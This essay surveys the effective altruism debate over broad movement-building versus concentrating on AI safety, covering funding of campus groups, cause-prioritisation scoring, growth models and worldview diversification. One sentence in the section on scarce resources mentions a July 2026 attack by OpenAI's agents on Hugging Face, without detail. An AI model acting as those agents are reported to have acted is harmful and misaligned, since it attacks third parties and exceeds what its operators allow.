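# Spreading effective altruist ideas widely or concentrating on AI safety: the strategic debate in the effective altruism movement

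## What the choice is between

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find what helps others most and then doing it, and the movement built around that project. Its early members worked mostly on poverty and disease in poor countries. Many members now think advanced artificial intelligence is the more urgent problem, and since about 2015 they have argued with the rest about what the movement should do as a result. One camp wants to spread EA's question and methods widely, so that people can apply them to whichever problem proves most important. The other wants to put the movement's limited money and people into AI safety, the technical and policy work aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI.

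The disagreement affects even small decisions, such as whom to pay on a campus. Suppose a funder can pay one organiser at one university for a year. The organiser could run a general EA group, where students read about malaria, factory farming, pandemics and AI and learn to compare them, or an AI safety group, where students study one risk and perhaps begin research on it.

Open Philanthropy faced this choice in 2022, when it opened a fellowship that paid organisers of either kind of group. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder in this area and gets its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The fellowship's grants from 2022 to 2024 came to about $6.8 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* page.

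Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, who announced the fellowship, wanted to keep funding EA groups and also try the alternative. Zabel observed that most people working to protect the long-term future had arrived through EA's philosophical arguments, and so recruited others the same way. She thought someone seeing the evidence on AI for the first time would be unlikely to choose such a roundabout route, since most people already agree that human extinction would be terrible. She also had survey evidence that student groups matter. People in the jobs her team valued most gave EA groups 6 to 7 per cent of the credit they assigned to all EA-related influences. Two thirds to three quarters of that, or 4 to 5 per cent of the total, went to student groups. These figures rely on people's own recollection, and the survey couldn't measure what AI safety groups at the same universities would have done, because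 hardly any existed.

A year later two experienced organisers set out the opposing cases. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023; CB stands for community building) reported that AI safety programmes at MIT drew about five times as many applications as EA programmes, with similar publicity. Around two dozen students in the AI safety programmes had excelled in international competitions or had serious research experience, and very few students like them came to EA events. In *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be?* (2023), Jessica McCurdy accepted that AI might well be the biggest problem but still saw reasons to hesitate. The successful AI safety groups were about a year old and were at top universities, with unusually talented organisers and plenty of money. EA groups had lasted longer and also produced people who went into AI safety, so an excellent EA group might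 produce more of them than a mediocre AI safety group.

Applications measure initial interest, but the funder is paying for careers, and the evidence on careers is thinner. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by UBC AI Safety at the University of British Columbia, reports that about seven former participants now work in the field. One organiser had expected more, given how keen the students seemed. In 2026, Kairos, a nonprofit that supports AI safety groups and trains researchers, identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. Kairos believes it caused a large share of those moves, but it has no comparison group, and nobody has compared such a count with a matching one for EA groups.

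Open Philanthropy eventually stopped using one application form for both EA groups and AI safety groups. At the end of 2024, it passed its EA groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs EA's main conferences and supports its local groups. It kept the AI safety groups until July 2025, when it handed them to Kairos, which supports them through a fellowship that excludes EA groups. An organiser now applies to either CEA or Kairos. Coefficient Giving has funded both organisations, so it still faces the same choice, with larger sums involved.

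### Why many members put AI first

In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, separates a research project on how a given amount of resources can do the most good from a practical project of acting on the answers. His definition names no cause. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's current online introduction, also defines effective altruism by principles: some actions do far more good than others, distance and species are poor reasons to care less about someone, beliefs should follow evidence, and money spent on one thing cannot go to another. The causes it describes include medical supplies for poor countries, factory farming, pandemics and AI.

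To choose among causes, EA's members commonly ask three things of a problem: its scale, its tractability (whether more work would make progress) and its neglectedness (how few resources it already gets). 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns these into numbers. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, and in 2025 it chose to concentrate on AI. Its version, which calls tractability "solvability", multiplies three ratios:

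good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The percentages cancel, leaving the quantity a donor wants. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, so that users can add scores instead of multiplying the factors.

AI safety scores well on scale if one accepts 80,000 Hours' yardstick, which assigns 14 points both to ending extreme poverty and to cutting the risk of human extinction by 1 per cent. Anyone who believes that making AI safe would cut that risk by 10 per cent must therefore give it 16 points, which represents ten times the scale of extreme poverty. This high score depends largely on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because extinction would also prevent every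 later generation from existing. 80,000 Hours calls the exchange rates between its yardsticks extremely uncertain.

Neglectedness also favours AI safety. *Effective altruism in depth* estimates that a few thousand researchers work on AI alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems true to human values, while hundreds of thousands or even millions work on making AI more powerful. On staff numbers alone, AI safety scores about 5 points for neglectedness, while global health, which receives some $300 billion a year, scores none. This gap implies that, in percentage terms, an extra dollar expands the AI safety effort several hundred times as much as it expands global health work. But the advantage shrinks as more people join the field. A field that grows from 100 workers to 1,000 loses two points, and one more recruit then adds a tenth as much value unless the problem has come to look larger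 or easier to solve. Even *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* listed AI's falling neglectedness as the main worry about its own argument.

The case for AI safety has the least evidence on tractability. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500, and it can base that estimate on decades of malaria control. AI safety has no comparable record of catastrophes averted, so scoring its tractability depends on judgement.

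Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that in 2016, 80,000 Hours rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world. On the logarithmic scale, a factor of a thousand is six points, so a sceptic who scores AI two points lower on each of the three factors would eliminate a lead of that size. Reasonable people can differ by two points on any one factor, which helps to explain why members who share a method reach such different conclusions.

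### Audience and causes are separate questions

"Going broad" involves deciding how wide an audience to address and how many causes to present to it, though people often argue about these as a single decision. There are examples of wide and narrow audiences being presented with either many causes or few.

| | Many causes | AI safety alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide audience** | Mass promotion of giving: the Giving What We Can pledge | Public campaigning on AI risk: the best-seller *Superintelligence*; canvassing for candidates who care about AI safety |
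| **Selective audience** | A university EA group with a small, committed core | A research fellowship in AI safety: SPAR |

Giving What We Can, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord launched in 2009, asks anyone with an income to pledge at least 10 per cent of it to effective charities. It estimates that each pledge brings these charities an extra $15,000 over the life of the pledge, so the scheme needs a great many people. University EA groups usually focus on a few people instead. The Centre for Effective Altruism's goal for 2027, given in *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*, is eight or more highly engaged graduates a year from each chosen university. Bergal and Zabel also preferred groups with a small core and serious discussion.

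AI safety work also includes both broad outreach and selective training. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) told general readers about the danger from advanced AI. SPAR, a program run by Kairos, pairs aspiring researchers with mentors. It received 6,000 applications in its latest round and expected to accept well over 500 people.

Separating the questions shows which projects each argument counts against. If the worry is that ideas get garbled as they spread, it applies to a popular book on AI risk as much as to a mass campaign for EA. The possibility that AI is the wrong priority counts against both the book and SPAR, however carefully SPAR picks its people. An organisation that works only on AI can still be part of EA, because it may have chosen AI cause-impartially, meaning only by comparing how much good it could do in each cause.

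### Community building and field building

Community building means recruiting, teaching and connecting people around EA as a whole, while field building does this for a single cause, whether or not the recruits share EA's principles. On a campus the two can look identical, since both may run reading groups and offer free food.

Most attempts at social change mix four approaches. Organisers can support a social movement, as American civil rights campaigners did by using boycotts and marches to press for new laws. They can build a field, as the founders of public health did by developing methods and training professionals to use them. They can develop a network, which is largely how diplomats created the United Nations. Or they can persuade organisations to take up a practice, as fair trade campaigners did with companies that buy coffee and cocoa.

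EA community builders do some of each. An introductory course for students works much like movement support, and a conference builds a network. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which ran from 2018 to 2025, helped create an academic field. EA has changed an organisation's practice when a foundation agrees to compare causes before it gives. People in AI safety also do all four, and loosely call all of it "field building". They have written popular books, founded a research centre at Berkeley, run workshops where newcomers meet employers, and started safety teams inside AI companies.

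A recruit to an EA group joins a community that works on several causes, so a student who stops believing in AI risk can move to animal welfare and keep the same friends and reading list. The same student would have a reason to leave an AI safety group. But an AI safety group can recruit a machine-learning student who has no interest in comparing charities and wants to prevent AI from killing everyone. McCurdy wanted leading universities to have both kinds of group, with the EA group as a place people could return to if their priorities changed.

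### What is scarce

Kairos and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) can't both spend the same dollar, but neither describes money as its main constraint. Kairos had 12 staff when it raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026 for two years of work. CEA had 66 staff and spent $21.8 million in 2025, according to its *Building sustainable momentum*.

Able people are harder to find, and the two sides compete directly for them. CEA calls staffing and recruitment its biggest bottlenecks. It began 2025 with one full-time communications employee, aimed for seven and ended with three, partly because rival organisations wanted the same small pool of people. Kairos argued in April 2026 that AI safety had become shorter of generalists, people who can run projects, than of researchers. It has since advertised generalist jobs at $105,000 to $145,000, and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay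 Area. Someone who could manage an EA conference could do many of those jobs.

The most direct trade-off is in organisers' time, since a student with a degree to finish can seldom run two groups well. After the Centre for Effective Altruism took over Open Philanthropy's EA groups, it was paying only two full-time organisers. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students willing to start groups, counted AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities in July 2026 and noted that the best candidates are often busy with other ambitions. Even so, organisers' time may be less valuable when moved from one kind of group to the other, because, as McCurdy pointed out, a student who cares deeply about doing good may find machine learning dull.

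Public attention is different, because AI safety can gain it without taking it from EA. Kairos saw applications to SPAR rise from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and many applicants to its programmes mentioned recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CEA's programmes grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025, while AI safety groups were also spreading.

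The attention each effort gets depends partly on a reputation they share. EA's reputation suffered in 2022 when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the prominent EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed. Polling by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies the EA movement as well as particular causes, suggests that the damage was limited. In early 2025, people who knew of EA still viewed it largely favourably, much as they had a year before. But a poor opinion of EA can make people less receptive to warnings about AI. An AFP explainer in The Standard reported that by autumn 2026 many in the Trump administration were blaming EA for exaggerated fears of the technology.

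## Early views on how widely to spread the ideas, 2009–2017

Effective altruism's early organisers wanted as many supporters as possible and courted the mass media to reach them. They were mostly promoting donations to fight poverty, and charities that hand out bednets can use more money almost regardless of how many donors they already have. Over the following years, several people tried to estimate the value of a new supporter and found that it depends a good deal on how that person is recruited. By 2017, CEA had turned away from the mass media.

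### What a recruit is worth

The simplest argument for growth is that a recruit's career can be worth more than the time spent recruiting them. In *The haste consideration*, Wage (2012) asked readers to imagine spending two years persuading one person to become at least as effective an altruist as themselves. If the recruit then worked for decades, those two years would achieve as much as the rest of the reader's own career would have, even if the reader never did anything altruistic again. Wage thought it plausible that an altruist's next two years matter more than all the later ones combined.

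The argument assumes, as Wage openly stated, that the recruit would have done nothing altruistic without the recruiter. But people who are easy to persuade may well have become altruistic anyway. If a recruiter spends two years persuading someone who would have joined unaided two years later, the recruiter gains only two years of that person's work and might as well have done the work directly.

Giving What We Can made a similar claim about money. Hutchinson (2015), in *Giving What We Can needs your help this Christmas!*, told donors that each dollar the organisation spent would move about $103 to top charities. That figure excluded donations members would have made anyway, but most of it was money pledged and not yet given. Members had so far given more than $10 million and pledged over $500 million. Six months earlier the estimate had been about $60, and staff expected it to settle between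 $20 and $60 as they hired more people.

Estimates of Giving What We Can's impact depend heavily on how much its members would have donated anyway. Its review of members who had joined before 2014 counted about $2.4 million in donations. It estimated that half of this would have gone to charity without Giving What We Can. Only $528,000, a little over a fifth of the total, was both additional and given to its top charities.

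Organisations also have to share the credit for a recruit. Around 80 people joined Giving What We Can through an event in Cambridge. Students ran it mostly on their own initiative, in a chapter that the central staff had helped to start. At the current estimate of $15,000 a pledge, those pledges are worth $1.2 million. If the students and the central staff both claim full credit, a donor who adds up their reports will count $2.4 million. Giving What We Can now credits $10,000 to whoever brings about a pledge and $5,000 to itself for keeping the pledger involved afterwards (Whitfield 2025, *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*).

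Whitfield put the organisation's multiplier at 6 for 2023–24, down from 30 for the previous three years, mainly because costs had risen and fewer people were pledging. Sceptical assumptions at every step lower it to 0.9, in which case donors would do slightly better to give directly to the charities. Only about 30 per cent of pledgers still record donations after five years, and surveys provided little evidence that most of the others were still donating. Recruiting donors has therefore probably paid for itself, but in recent years it has returned a few dollars for each dollar spent, far less than a hundred.

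Wage's argument is also weaker if growth eventually levels off. In *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, Tomasik gave the example of something that roughly doubles each year from 1 until it reaches a plateau of 50. Starting a year earlier looks like a gain of 100 per cent, but it raises the total over the example's 23 years by only 5.5 per cent, because it just brings the plateau forward. Tomasik also applied the argument to the past. If a movement grows by 50 per cent a year, one activist's work in 1975 would have been worth that of almost 200,000 activists in 2005, which is hard to believe.

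Tomasik allowed an important exception. If advanced AI arrives while a movement is still growing steeply, and whoever shapes the AI permanently fixes the world's values, then the movement's size at that time is what matters, and an early start could be very valuable.

### How publicity can shrink a movement

The debate's standard model comes from *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a working paper produced within CEA. The model describes each person by their awareness, which is how much they know about the movement, and their inclination, which is how favourably they regard it or would if they knew more. People who know a lot about the movement become members if they like it and opponents if they dislike it, and opponents can make people who hear about the movement later view it less favourably.

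Some promotion mainly raises awareness, such as a stunt that gets into the news. Cotton-Barratt called this publicity. He used "advocacy" for promotion that reaches fewer people but leaves them better disposed, such as a persuasive newspaper article. Which works better depends on where the movement will end up, and he considered four possibilities:

- Saturation: members finish the useful work and drift away.
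- Acceptance: nearly everyone comes to agree, as with taking lead out of consumer products.
- Collapse: people turn against the movement or lose interest.
- Controversy: nearly everyone knows about the movement and they remain divided, as over abortion.

Under saturation or acceptance the movement has a natural final size, so promotion can only bring it forward. Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will level off at 100,000. An organiser who brings in 10 extra people moves the whole growth curve forward by a day. The benefit is

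(eventual size − current size) × time gained

which here means 90,000 people working for one day, or about 250 years of one person's work. Each recruit is therefore worth about 25 years. If the movement will stop at 20,000 members, a recruit is worth only 2.5 years, and if it will reach 10 million, 2,500 years. Publicity is often the better choice in these cases, because speed is all that promotion can improve.

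Cotton-Barratt thought effective altruism would most likely become controversial, in which case promotion can also change the movement's final size. In a hypothetical country of a million people, 10,000 have heard of a movement and 10 per cent of those support it. A quiet campaign of talks reaches another 10,000 people and leaves that share unchanged. A loud campaign of provocative adverts reaches another 50,000, but it annoys some of them and colours what everyone hears afterwards, so the share falls to 8 per cent.

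| | People who have heard of the movement after the campaign | Supporters after the campaign | Supporters once everyone has heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quiet campaign** | 20,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| **Loud campaign** | 60,000 | 4,800 | 80,000 |

At first the loud campaign looks like a clear success, with more than twice as many supporters. It ends with 20,000 fewer.

Cotton-Barratt weighed the value of the early lead against the later loss. In his example, a movement of 10,000 people is on course to reach a million. A controversial campaign wins it 300 people, a month's growth, but permanently puts off 1 per cent of its potential supporters, leaving it with 10,000 fewer members in the end. Gaining a month adds roughly 80,000 person-years of work. Having fewer members loses 200,000 person-years over the two decades after growth stops, so the campaign does more than twice as much harm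 as good. But if people forgot the controversy within about eight years of growth stopping, the campaign would do more good than harm.

He then valued a new member of the effective altruism movement at about $300,000 of charitable work, and a noticeable improvement in one person's opinion of it at about $150,000. He said the numbers were "basically pulled out of my head", and he based them on the movement's eventual effort averaging $10 billion a year across the outcomes he considered possible. That average was raised by a one-in-ten chance that the movement would reach 50 million people or more.

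Growth soon fell far short of such a path. *What caused EA movement growth to slow down?* estimated that the movement had at most 20,000 members in 2019, whereas doubling every year since 2009 would have produced at least 100,000. If the movement had stopped growing at that size, with each member contributing $5,000 a year, Cotton-Barratt's method would value a recruit at under $7,000 before his final discounts, compared with $700,000 under his own assumptions.

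His practical advice, which depended less on these numbers, was that members should avoid hostility and moralising and win over respected communicators early. He also counted direct work as a form of promotion, because outsiders take a movement more seriously when it has something to show. This mattered most for existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. Charities could already show what a donation against malaria achieves, but a shortage of credible work limited the attention existential risks received. By this reasoning, an early AI safety researcher who produced convincing work was also recruiting people, perhaps more effectively than a publicist could.

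In *Movement Development*, a talk at the movement's main conference, Wiblin (2015) set out the case against growth, including the effort of bringing new members up to speed. In a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt agreed that he had left out a disadvantage of size. Members of a large movement have to spend more effort communicating and coordinating, and some people can contribute much more than others to a given problem, so the best community for some problems might be quite small. He had missed this partly because his main example was poverty, where extra supporters help even a large movement. As effective altruists moved from raising donations towards research on AI and other risks, the case for a large movement became weaker.

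### Why CEA gave up on the mass media

Cotton-Barratt's model allows for a movement that people dislike once they understand it. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017), who worked at CEA, was more worried about people who had never understood it. Fidelity means how accurately an idea is passed from person to person. It is low in the game of telephone, where a whispered message gets garbled along the line, and high when someone forwards an email. Vaughan thought effective altruism was easy to garble because it contains many ideas that depend on one another and need qualifying.

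Vaughan's main example was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Someone considering it properly has to ask who would otherwise take the job, what they themselves are good at compared with other people, and which skills they would gain. MacAskill and others had given the press a simple version, and the headlines included "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

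Vaughan judged a channel by its breadth (how many ideas it has room for), its depth (how much nuance each idea can have), its environment (whether people there are ready to change their minds) and its feedback (whether speakers can adapt the message in response to how people take it). A political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long conversation does well on them, partly because the speaker can notice a puzzled look and try again. A news story may have room for only one or two ideas in outline, and the person interviewed doesn't find out what readers misunderstood.

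The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) therefore moved its effort from the mass media to books and podcasts, put more into conferences and local groups, and tried to give its ideas academic standing. It also chose to concentrate on informing people who were already sympathetic. CEA explained in *Models of Community Building* that people's inclination towards its ideas seems harder to change than their awareness of them.

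Vaughan also raised the possibility of dilution. If "high-impact cause" came to mean any cause with some evidence behind it, being an effective altruist would commit people to very little. Vaughan was unsure how serious this danger was.

### First impressions in new languages

*Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (Todd, 2018) applied the same reasoning to countries where few people had heard of the movement. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued that a first impression is hard to reverse because articles stay online and people seldom revise what they first heard. Many people still thought 80,000 Hours was mainly about earning to give, although it had repeatedly said that this was not usually the best option. He argued that organisers introducing the ideas in a new language had a chance to avoid such mistakes, but would lose it if they rushed.

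Translations into Chinese could easily go wrong. The first version of "effective altruism" used a word for altruism that implied great self-sacrifice, and the whole phrase sounded foreign and ideological in a political sense. One proposed translation of "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game. Todd suggested that Chinese readers might respond better to Mozi, a philosopher who wrote about universal concern around 400 BC, than to Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose arguments about poverty helped inspire the movement.

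Todd wanted organisers to start with personal contacts, build a community of around 100 people, and test written material on them before publishing any. He thought they would lose little by ignoring larger audiences, because someone who puts in ten times the effort of a casual supporter and directs it ten times as well does a hundred times as much good.

People who had built groups abroad disagreed about this. A member of the Effective Altruism Foundation, which worked in Germany and Switzerland, backed Todd. Journalists there kept returning to charitable donations and Singer's views on infanticide, and the foundation found it hard to escape either association. A Czech organiser reported that short media messages, a few translated articles and conferences had worked, and that waiting longer might have ended the group because its founders had other things to do. The organiser also thought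 personal contact favoured people with fluent English, degrees from famous universities and friends already in the movement. David Moss, who studied local groups, pointed out that even small groups need something to read in their own language.

By 2022 Todd was more in favour of expansion and of mass outreach in general. He still wanted a capable team of native speakers in place first, but wished he had stressed the importance of new languages more.

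### How the worry about fidelity has held up

The experience of 80,000 Hours and the German group suggests that early labels stick, but the media were not solely to blame. Todd complained that *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's 2015 introduction to the movement, had taught readers that effective altruism was about donations and global health. Books were among the channels CEA preferred, and this one had conveyed its ideas well enough, but leaders' priorities had since shifted towards catastrophic risks and the long-term future. *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of 'Doing Good'* (2023), a critical history, notes that AI and other existential risks had topped 80,000 Hours' list of problems since 2016. Once a position changes, an accurate account of the old one can mislead people as much as a garbled account of the new one, and using a more careful channel doesn't prevent this.

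It is less clear that simplified coverage leaves the movement with fewer supporters. Arepo (2022), in *Revisiting EA's media policy*, objected that the fidelity model rested on a few anecdotes and on the assumption that altering an idea makes it worse. The animal rights movement altered Singer's original argument, and people who cut down on meat follow a weaker version of his advice. Arepo thought both had done animals a lot of good.

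Avoiding journalists also lets other people shape the coverage. Arepo was involved with a hotel in Blackpool that housed people doing altruistic work. The organisers invited a journalist from *The Economist*, but then took a friend's advice and turned him away at the door. His article reported that no resident was keen to talk and quoted a local hotelier who called them "noisy fuckers". Longtermism had a similar problem in Germany, where, according to *Translating EA online content*, press coverage was mostly negative and there was almost no German-language material to counter it.

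Others defended CEA's caution from their own experience. One commenter said that almost everyone they knew who had given interviews about the community regretted it. Another had talked to a reporter in Seattle around 2014, and the resulting article criticised young donors for caring about poverty abroad instead of the opera. However, a reader who remembered the article thought it would have done no harm among the kind of people effective altruism wanted to attract.

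The figures on recruitment are hard to interpret. Todd cited a survey in which more people had come into the movement through personal referral than through any other route, and comparatively few through the media. But CEA had already been steering away from the media, so there may have been little coverage to draw people in. An assessment of local groups in 2017 found that the groups drawing the most newcomers to events were all outside Britain and America and seemed to gain few members from them. This fits Todd's view of mass outreach, but Moss, who had worked on the assessment, suggested that newcomers there may have lacked translated material to read afterwards.

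The movement's reputation also largely survived the much worse publicity of the FTX collapse, which gave many people their first impression of effective altruism. This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of a single low-fidelity campaign, but it gives little support to the idea that one bad impression permanently shrinks a movement. CEA returned to growth in 2025 under the strategy that *Stewardship* (Robinson and Howie, 2025) set out.

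Being selective may also have slowed the movement's growth. *Why hasn't effective altruism grown since 2015?* found that Google searches for effective altruism peaked in 2017 and then fell back to about their 2015 level, although several organisations were spending money on growth. CEA's caution may have contributed, but the number of people who like the ideas may also be limited.

A selective movement can also miss people it would want. Sotala (2017), in *An argument for broad and inclusive "mindset-focused EA"*, proposed teaching people to be more effective within whatever cause they already cared about, hoping to change the wider culture. Sophia, in *Sophia's Shortform*, suggested that exceptional people often need the same easy introductions as everyone else, so broad appeal might help the movement find them.

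### Recruiting before the best cause is known

Jess Whittlestone's *Building an Effective Altruism Community* (2017) argued that community building especially suited people who didn't know which problem was most pressing or expected to change their minds. Donors who fund the recruitment of altruists, unlike those who fund malaria nets, leave the choice of cause to people who may know more in ten years' time. Funders with the same doubts can also divide their money among several worldviews. The argument is much weaker for people who are confident that one cause matters most, as many supporters of AI safety are.

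She also thought community building could help people with different priorities cooperate. Suppose Alice cares most about poverty and Bob about animals, and each has $100. Each thinks a dollar spent on the community does 60 per cent as much for their cause as a dollar given directly. If both give directly, each cause gets $100 of value. If both give to the community, each cause gets 60 per cent of $200, or $120.

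The bargain depends on trust, because Alice would do even better if she gave directly while Bob kept his side of it. It also depends on what recruits go on to do. If so many chose AI safety that a dollar spent on the community did less than half as much for poverty as a direct donation, Alice would do better without the bargain.

Whittlestone accepted that a movement recommending its own growth can look self-serving, and that a movement whose members only recruited would achieve nothing. She also acknowledged that working on a concrete problem might be the best way to build skills that could be useful elsewhere.

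Her main argument assumes that recruits will switch causes when the evidence changes. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, written nine years after Wage's article, questioned this. A commenter replied with an example in which someone spends a year recruiting instead of working on a cause, and so gains two years of other people's work. Five years later, a different cause looks ten times as valuable, but only a quarter of the recruits switch to it. That still yields half a year of work worth ten times as much, or five times what the recruiter would have achieved directly. On these numbers, recruiting is the better choice as long as more than one recruit in twenty switches.

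The author conceded the point about the arithmetic but still thought recruitment was a poor way to deal with uncertainty, because people who join for one cause rarely take up another. Effective altruists had told newcomers that they were joining to help answer a question. When leaders changed their answer, many members complained that the new message did not represent the movement.

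## The case for hedging across causes, from 2016 on

A movement that doubts its own ranking of causes can recruit people who are willing to switch, as Whittlestone proposed. It can also hedge, which means keeping resources in several causes, or keeping them easy to move, in case the favoured cause proves mistaken. People use the word for four separate arguments, and it is possible to accept one and reject the others:

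- Diminishing returns: the best projects in a cause run out, so further money does more good elsewhere.
- Risk aversion: a donor prefers a good chance of achieving something to a small chance of achieving a great deal.
- Moral uncertainty: nobody can prove which moral view is right, so each plausible view should have some say.
- Option value: people and knowledge spread over several causes make it easier to change course later.

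Rethink Priorities' *Taking Uncertainty Seriously (or, Why Tools Matter)* also lists returns, risk and moral uncertainty as distinct reasons to split donations between causes. These reasons lead to very different amounts of hedging, especially when one cause might be hundreds of times better than another.

### When the best projects run out

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, explained why the foundation funded several causes. He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs, whether about facts, morality or how to reason under uncertainty, that favours one kind of giving. Worldview diversification means putting substantial, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview that seems highly plausible.

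He began with the case against it. At the time, GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that each cent spent on campaigns against cages improved hens' lives by the equivalent of one hen-year of life. If a hen's year matters as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. They still do 100 times as much if people matter 100 times more than hens, and no good at all if hens don't matter. It would be a strange coincidence if the two did about the same amount of good per dollar. One worldview is therefore probably far better than the others, and a funder might do best to back its best guess.

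Karnofsky replied that extra money does much less good as a cause receives more funding. He thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could pay for the best opportunities in a field such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, and that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder is choosing among ten worldviews, and one is five times as good as each of the others. An equal split achieves 5 units of good in the best one and 1 in each of the other nine, or 14 in total. Putting all the money into the best one doubles its 5 units to 10. Concentration does more good than an equal split only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

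The argument for splitting money across worldviews is stronger if funders may be wrong about what each one is worth. Karnofsky imagined that one of the ten worldviews, and nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units, while another is worth nothing. An equal split is certain to include the valuable one and achieves roughly 1,000 units. A funder who puts everything into one worldview has a one-in-ten chance of achieving 2,000 units and will otherwise achieve very little, which averages about 200. Diminishing returns account for nearly all of this gap. If ten times the money did ten times the good, the two strategies would achieve almost the same amount on average.

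Karnofsky accepted that none of this would outweigh a difference in value of orders of magnitude between worldviews. But he thought the main worldviews were roughly comparable once he allowed for doubts about his whole method of estimating value. Supporters of AI safety often disagree that they are comparable.

### Dividing a budget

A simple model shows how much depends on it. Let p be the probability that the case for prioritising AI holds, A the value of AI safety work if it does, and B the value of work on other causes, which stays the same either way. Assume logarithmic returns, so that each doubling of spending on a cause adds the same amount of good. If s is the share of the budget that goes to AI, the funder wants to maximise

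pA × log(s) + B × log(1 − s)

At the best split, moving a dollar from one side to the other gains nothing. That happens when pA ÷ s equals B ÷ (1 − s), which gives

best AI share = pA ÷ (pA + B)

If returns don't diminish at all, the funder should simply put everything into whichever is larger, pA or B. With B set at 1, the results are:

| Value of AI safety if the case holds | Probability that it holds | AI share, logarithmic returns | AI share, constant returns |
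|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 29% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 99% | 100% |

If AI safety is worth four times as much as other causes and returns are constant, the whole budget would switch to AI as soon as the probability passed 25 per cent. With logarithmic returns, which diminish as spending grows, other causes would still get a third of the money at a probability of 50 per cent, and AI would get more than a quarter at 10 per cent.

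If AI safety is worth a thousand times as much, the protection almost disappears. At even odds, a funder with $100 million would leave about $200,000 for all other causes. Lowering the probability to 10 per cent raises that to only about $1 million. Anyone who believes the gap is this large, as 80,000 Hours did in 2016 when it compared AI risk with health in poor countries, needs a different reason to hedge.

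The exact shape of the returns matters less. If Karnofsky's rule that ten times the money does twice the good held at every scale, the AI shares in the first two rows would be 73 and 21 per cent.

Other people's spending matters more, because the formula describes the best division of all the money that reaches these causes. In the first row, AI should receive 67 per cent of that money. If outsiders already give other causes half as much as the movement's entire budget, then the movement's budget is 67 per cent of the total, and all of it should go to AI. If outsiders start funding AI safety, the same reasoning favours spending more of the movement's money on other causes. However, outside money counts in full only if it funds equally good projects, and most of the world's health spending goes on things GiveWell would not recommend.

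### Whether a confident donor should diversify

The usual objection to a portfolio of causes is that someone who knows the best option should choose it. Effective altruists tell donors to find the most effective charity, and they don't normally advise adding less effective ones for balance. Someone who thinks AI safety is far better than any other cause can reasonably ask why the same advice shouldn't apply to causes.

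The objection is right for a small donor, even if returns diminish. If AI safety should get 67 per cent of a total of $100 million but currently gets half, a donor with $100,000 should give all of it to AI safety, which will still be well short of its ideal share. Dividing the donation in the ideal proportions would send about $33,000 to causes that already have too much. Karnofsky said that worldview diversification made no sense for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

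A whole movement is in a different position because it can spend enough to fund all the best projects in a cause. Its members also disagree, so they can't simply use their own confidence to decide how to spend money they hold in common. In the model with a value of 4, someone who is 90 per cent sure of the AI case would give AI safety 78 per cent of the budget, and someone who is 10 per cent sure would give it 29 per cent. Karnofsky took such disagreement as evidence in itself, since intelligent people who knew the arguments for each worldview still rejected it.

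A movement's size does little to diversify its spending if the members agree that AI safety is a thousand times better, because the model then reduces AI safety's share only from 100 to 99.8 per cent. A movement may also be less varied than its membership suggests. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* discusses a concern raised by Jack Lewars, who writes about the concentration of funding, that a single philosophical error can spread through the whole system when one funder with one outlook dominates. Many small donors who each back one cause may spread money across causes better than one large funder with a strong opinion.

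### The fear of achieving nothing

Investors spread their money partly because losing everything would ruin them. Karnofsky argued that this reason doesn't apply to charity. A foundation whose grants fail has wasted the money, but it suffers nothing comparable to bankruptcy, so he thought it should accept a high risk of failure when the potential success is large enough.

Some donors want to be reasonably sure that their own giving makes a difference. Rethink Priorities' Portfolio Builder, an online tool for dividing a charitable budget, allows for this preference. If five charities each have an independent 20 per cent chance of success, a donor who picks one has an 80 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Splitting the money among all five cuts that to 33 per cent, and the expected amount of good stays the same if returns are constant. These donors will also tend to prefer bednets to AI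 research, since a research project is more likely to achieve nothing.

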